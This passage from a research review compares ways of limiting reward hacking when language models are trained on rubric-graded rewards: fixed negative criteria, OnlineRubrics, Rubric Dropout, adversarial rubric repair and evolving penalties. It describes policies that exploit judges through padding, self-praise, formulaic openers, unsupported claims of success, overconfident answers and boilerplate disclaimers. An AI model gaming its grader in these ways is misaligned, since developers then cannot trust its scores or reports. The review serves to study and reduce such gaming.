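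*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, such as a request that sets the tone, format and length at once. The researchers warn that a policy can exploit particular criteria, so they added more criteria to the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang and colleagues) describes these additions as a fixed list of negative criteria for known failures.

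There is little evidence of how much such rules help. Moonshot reports no measurements for its two rules. Meta's method raised Maverick's score on the team's own benchmark by 6.7 points, and He et al. report that their ablations support each component. But the method also included a trained rubric writer and a trained judge, so the 6.7-point gain doesn't show how much the extra criteria contributed. The benchmark counts an answer as correct only if a model, o3-mini, accepts it on every criterion, so an answer that fools judges could score higher there too.

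Adding fixed requirements to rubrics had small, mixed effects in a more direct test by Rezaei and colleagues. They trained one policy on human-written rubrics and another on the same rubrics plus a set of general requirements that applied to every prompt. The requirements lowered the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 46.4% to 44.4% but raised its length-adjusted rate from 28.0% to 30.3%, which would make sense if they discouraged padding. The policy also gained 1.4 points on Arena-Hard and lost 3.1 on the team's own general prompts.

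A rule also works only while some answers follow it. Only differences within a group affect training, so a penalty for opening with a compliment has no effect when all 16 answers in the group do it. When 95% of answers open that way, this happens in 44% of groups. The rule therefore has more effect early in training, before the habit has spread.

Developers can also require the judge to give evidence instead of banning a phrase. *OPD Before RL* regraded answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion, to measure how much false claims of success had inflated the scores. Under this requirement, claiming to explain something earns nothing unless the answer contains the explanation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related training method that uses programs to check criteria where possible and shows the judge only the context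 it needs for each one. Both approaches suit criteria about content better than criteria about tone, because tone depends on the whole answer.

### How a rule can favour overconfidence

Moonshot warns that K2 may sound overconfident, even on ambiguous questions, because the rules penalise hedging and the criteria reward a single clear answer. The printed clarity criterion does reward such answers, but neither printed rule penalises hedging. The rule against self-praise prohibits explaining why an answer is good, not expressing doubt with a phrase such as "I may be wrong about this". Moonshot may have used a broader rule than the one it printed, or the critic may have applied the printed rule to any remark about an answer's reliability.

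A simple model shows when a penalty for hedging leads to overconfidence. Suppose an answer tells the woman with the job offer that asking for more time carries no risk. Let p be the probability that this is true, and q the probability that the judge notices if it is false. A false claim that the judge notices costs L if the answer states it flatly and nothing if the answer hedges it, while hedging always costs h. Hedging then pays only if

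(1 − p) · q · L > h.

With L = 0.5 and h = 0.05, if the judge detects every false claim, hedging is worthwhile whenever the policy's confidence is below 90%. If the judge detects one false claim in five, the threshold falls to 50%. If it detects one in ten, hedging is never worthwhile, and the policy scores highest by stating everything as certain. K2's core criteria don't cover truth, so its critic may be closer to the judge that detects one in ten.

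*Kimi K2* doesn't measure this effect. The most direct evidence comes from *ImpossibleRubrics*, where attacks on a generic rubric that penalised hedging often succeeded on the hard tasks. But most rubrics that models wrote specifically for those tasks did no better, so the penalty for hedging can't be the only cause. Tripathi and colleagues tested the effect of making losing answers more assertive, but they didn't add hedges to correct answers.

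Rewarding caution can cause the opposite problem. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a policy can meet a criterion about consulting a healthcare provider by adding a standard disclaimer, without reasoning about safety. A better rule would make the value of a hedge depend on the evidence. Moonshot could test its critic on pairs of correct answers that differ only in a hedge, using some questions that have a certain answer and some that don't. A good critic would prefer the hedged answer only when the question has no certain answer.

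### New criteria from the current answers

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, adds criteria to human-written rubrics while the policy trains. Human-written rubrics tend to list what a good answer contains more than what it should avoid. For example, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide might reward mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this and adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same score as one that leaves the remark out. The added criteria are meant to fill such gaps.

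Before each update, the method does the following for every prompt:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control policy writes another eight. The control is either the policy before training or the policy from the previous step.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in eight pairs. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs of reward hacking, and turns them into weighted criteria.
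3. A further call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the rollouts on the original and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error that missing criteria cause. If g_true is the training gradient under the complete rubric and g_rubric the gradient under the rubric in use, then

‖g_true − g_rubric‖ ≤ √(E‖∇ log π‖²) · (total weight of the missing criteria).

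The square root measures how strongly the policy's log-probabilities respond to changes in its parameters. Adding a missing criterion reduces the second factor, which tightens the bound. But the derivation assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, and a mistaken criterion would add its own error.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with each kind of reward. The table gives win rates in percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the comparisons in the first column, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer in both orders of presentation.

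| Source of the reward | Against the untrained policy | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Grade from 1 to 10, no rubric | 51.3 | 42.2 | 26.9 | 51.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, initial policy as control | 67.6 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
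| OnlineRubrics, previous policy as control | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

OnlineRubrics did better than the fixed rubric on every measure, and the fixed rubric did better than the judge without one. But on AlpacaEval, the fixed rubric's gain disappears after adjusting for length, and OnlineRubrics' lead over the fixed rubric shrinks from about 8 points to about 3, so much of the raw gain probably came from longer answers. In a separate run on expert science prompts, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 36.2% with the fixed rubric to 38.1% with the better variant of OnlineRubrics, a small gain that can't come from a judge's preference for a writing style.

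The comparison with criteria drawn from single answers doesn't isolate the benefit of using two answers at once. In that baseline, o3-mini received only answers from the untrained policy, which couldn't include tricks that developed during training.

The new criteria may also encourage padding. For a question about synthesising a chemical, the paper prints 13 criteria from one variant. One rewards a concise answer, but others reward reaction monitoring, a purification strategy, an alternative route, a cost analysis and advice on scaling up. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from Scale AI, attributes long and inaccurate medical answers to this kind of imbalance. Resistance to gaming made up 7.7% of the themes in the new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues didn't track a training judge against a reference judge or count tricks in the answers, so their results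 show better policies but not how much hacking the method prevented.

### Hiding part of the rubric

Rubric Dropout removes a random share f of the criteria from the reward at each step, always keeping at least three, and leaves the rubric's wording unchanged. Yang and colleagues reason that a fixed criterion gives the policy a stable target. For example, if opening every answer with a tidy summary satisfies "well-organized", the policy gets that credit at every step and on every prompt with that criterion.

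If m_k is 1 for a criterion that stays and 0 for one that drops out, w_k is its weight and s_k the judge's verdict, the reward becomes

R = (sum of m_k · w_k · s_k) / (sum of m_k · w_k).

All 16 answers to a prompt share the same selection. Otherwise one answer could beat another merely because it had an easier list.

On average, dropout doesn't change which answers lead before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but it makes some leads less reliable than others. Suppose answer A leads its group by four points on one criterion, and answer B leads by one point on each of four criteria. If dropout keeps each criterion with probability one half, both answers lead by two points on average. But A's lead is either zero or four, with a standard deviation of two, while B's has a standard deviation of one. An advantage that depends on a single criterion is therefore noisier. Yang and colleagues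 offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it is the mechanism.

The results in the table come from the two-judge setup described earlier, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. They are averages over steps 400 to 600 on prompts outside the training data. The gap is the training judge's score minus the reference judge's.

| Policy and subject | Reference score: none, 30%, 50% dropped | Gap in points: none, 30%, 50% dropped |
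|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 | 40.3, 38.7, 38.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 | 46.9, 43.2, 44.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 | 50.0, 50.7, 52.5 |
| 8B, science | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 | 37.2, 29.9, 29.5 |
| 4B, science | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 | 46.6, 40.1, 43.2 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 | 48.1, 45.2, 43.9 |

Dropout improved the reference score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the twelfth. The evidence that dropout helps is convincing in science, but the medical gains are about as large as the variation between runs. When Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, almost the same as the 23.2 without dropout. Nearly every other setting had only one run.

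Dropout also only slows the decline. In science, the 8B policy's reference score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peak without dropout was 67.5, while the policy with dropout later averaged 57.4. A developer who can afford a reference judge would therefore gain more by stopping training near the peak than by adding dropout and continuing. But Claude, the reference judge, costs about 20 times as much per token as the training judge, while dropout needs no extra calls.

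Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If a rubric states the same requirement twice and each copy drops out with probability one half, both disappear in only a quarter of steps. Yang and colleagues' second version, Block Dropout, groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit. In the reported comparisons, its reference scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout's. The 2.8-point gain comes from the 4B medical policy, for which the researchers ran each version twice and compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

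Neither version fixes a bad criterion. One medical rubric in the training data requires two names for the same injury to appear at least twice each, and hiding that requirement half the time still rewards repetition. Hiding criteria also wouldn't remove a judge's preference for compliments if that preference affected the verdict on every criterion.

### Attacking the rubric before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in a rubric before the policy can exploit them. One model writes a rubric and then tries to defeat it. In each round, an attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the flaw. The attack counts only if a verifier gives the answer full marks and a quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, confirms that the flaw is real and serious. A repair agent then revises the rubric. The revision is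 kept if the attacking answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

For the job offer, suppose the first rubric requires only that the answer suggest requesting more time and consider who could care for the father. An attacker could meet both criteria and falsely claim that every employer must allow 14 days. If the quality judge recognised the error, the repaired rubric might require a basis for any claimed legal right to an extension. The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

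The first test used nine sets of answer pairs with known preferences. Average accuracy rose from 70.1% with the original rubrics to 77.1% with the repaired ones, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible flaws (71.7%) or wrote answers that met the rubric without deliberate flaws (72.8%). On one benchmark, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came mostly from better criteria.

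They then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Policy | Untrained | Original rubrics | Best competing method | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.6% | 18.2% | 22.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 30.2% | 32.4% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 42.4% |

Repairing the rubrics clearly helped the smallest policy. The benchmark has only 805 requests, so its standard error is about 1.5 points and the leads over the best competitor are uncertain. RubricArmor also had the highest average on difficult medical conversations, which were not part of the training.

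Yang, Zhang and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. GPT-4.1 judged the policies, and GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller model from the same family, was the training judge, so the two may share preferences. The paper doesn't show whether the two judges' scores would diverge in longer training. It also doesn't test the finished rubrics with a different attacker, although *ImpossibleRubrics* provides a procedure for that.

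The agents that write, attack, judge and repair the rubric all use the same model, which is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in the main experiments. If that model treated the 14-day rule as true, its quality judge would probably reject the attack and the gap would remain. Using another company's model as the quality judge might catch some of these cases at little extra cost.

### Penalties that follow the policy

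*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) adds negative criteria to a scalar reward model rather than to a rubric. The method, Dynalize, could in principle correct any judge. Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for flaws in those that scored above their group's average. It ignores flaws in low-scoring answers because training already discourages them. A flaw becomes a penalty only if it appears in answers to at least two prompts and differs from those already on the list. Each round adds at most one penalty.

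A smaller model then checks every rollout against the current list. The reward is

r = (reward model's score) − 0.5 · (number of penalties the answer triggers).

The method removes a penalty from the list when no sampled answer triggers it, but can add it back later. In creative writing, it added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on clinical counselling and on short stories. When the reward model was the only source of reward, the scores it gave kept rising while performance on outside benchmarks declined. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, and by the end nearly every story contained the word "galactic". Some habits also appeared in the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model didn't score.

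| Task and benchmark | Reward model alone: best, final phase | With evolving penalties: best, final phase |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Stories, EQ-Bench Creative Writing (0–100) | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

Unlike Rubric Dropout, the penalties clearly raised the best score in both tasks and reduced the later decline. However, GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, so the higher scores could have reflected its own bias against the penalized habits. To check this, Baldo and colleagues had Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rate the same counselling conversations. In the final phase, both still rated the policy with penalties higher, by 0.46 and 0.64 points. The researchers did not repeat the check for stories.

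About half of the counselling gain came from one of MindEval's five scales, which rates whether replies sound natural and not formulaic. The policy gained 1.14 points on that scale and an average of 0.29 on the other four. Penalties aimed largely at formulaic phrases would be expected to produce this pattern, but the smaller gains in accuracy, conduct and the relationship with the patient suggest that the penalties improved more than style.

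The counselling penalties also show how a growing list can create its own biases. One penalises telling patients what they have realised before they have agreed with it. Another penalises opening an observation with a hedge such as "tell me if this misses the mark". A counsellor offering an interpretation therefore risks the first penalty if they state it plainly and the second if they offer it tentatively. According to its description, the second penalty applies because the hedge makes the reply less direct and confident, which is similar to the ban on hedging that Moonshot describes. A third penalises softening a question with a phrase such as "if you're up for it". None of MindEval's scales specifically measures whether the policy's confidence matches the evidence.

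Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred answer avoided the discovered habits, then trained a new policy on the revised model. The benchmark score rose and fell as before, and the policy learned mostly different tricks. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed list of prohibitions, though it may be weaker for rubrics, because a judge can read a prohibition that a scalar model would have to learn from examples.

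### Choosing between the methods

The methods address different weaknesses, so their scores don't rank them.

| Method | What it repairs | Extra work | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Tricks the developers already know | Writing the rules | No separate measurement by Moonshot |
| OnlineRubrics | Missing criteria that differences between answers reveal | About nine model calls per prompt at every step | Gemini 2.5 Pro and benchmark judges |
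| Rubric Dropout | Overfitting to a fixed list | None, or one grouping of criteria for Block Dropout | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| RubricArmor | Missing or vague criteria | Up to seven rounds of attack and repair per prompt, before training | GPT-4.1, from the training judge's family |
| Evolving penalties | Tricks that appear during training | A proposal every five steps and an extra check of every answer | GLM 5.2, which wrote the penalties, with two more judges for counselling |

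OnlineRubrics made about 40,000 extra calls over three passes through the 1,500 general prompts, and another run would need them again. RubricArmor does its extra work only once, because developers can reuse a repaired rubric for other policies. But it can repair only gaps that its attacker finds, while OnlineRubrics and evolving penalties respond to what the policy actually does. Those responses come late. In the counselling run, "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties until a rule penalised it.

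Only the experiments on Rubric Dropout and evolving penalties tracked both the training reward and an outside measure throughout the same run, which is the more direct way to observe reward hacking. The outside judges in all four projects were language models, so a preference they share with the training judge could still be mistaken for quality.

Developers could combine the methods, for instance by repairing the rubric before training, hiding part of it at each step and adding penalties when a new habit spreads. Criteria that must always apply, such as prohibitions, would need to be exempt from random hiding, because hiding them half the time would weaken them. Yang and colleagues suggest this exemption but haven't tested it.

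Developers using a self-critique reward would also have to decide which model looks for exploits. Rezaei and colleagues, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, and Baldo and colleagues all trained Qwen policies and used models from other companies to find gaps in the rubrics. If K2 searched its own answers for exploits, it could miss the same flaws it misses as a critic.
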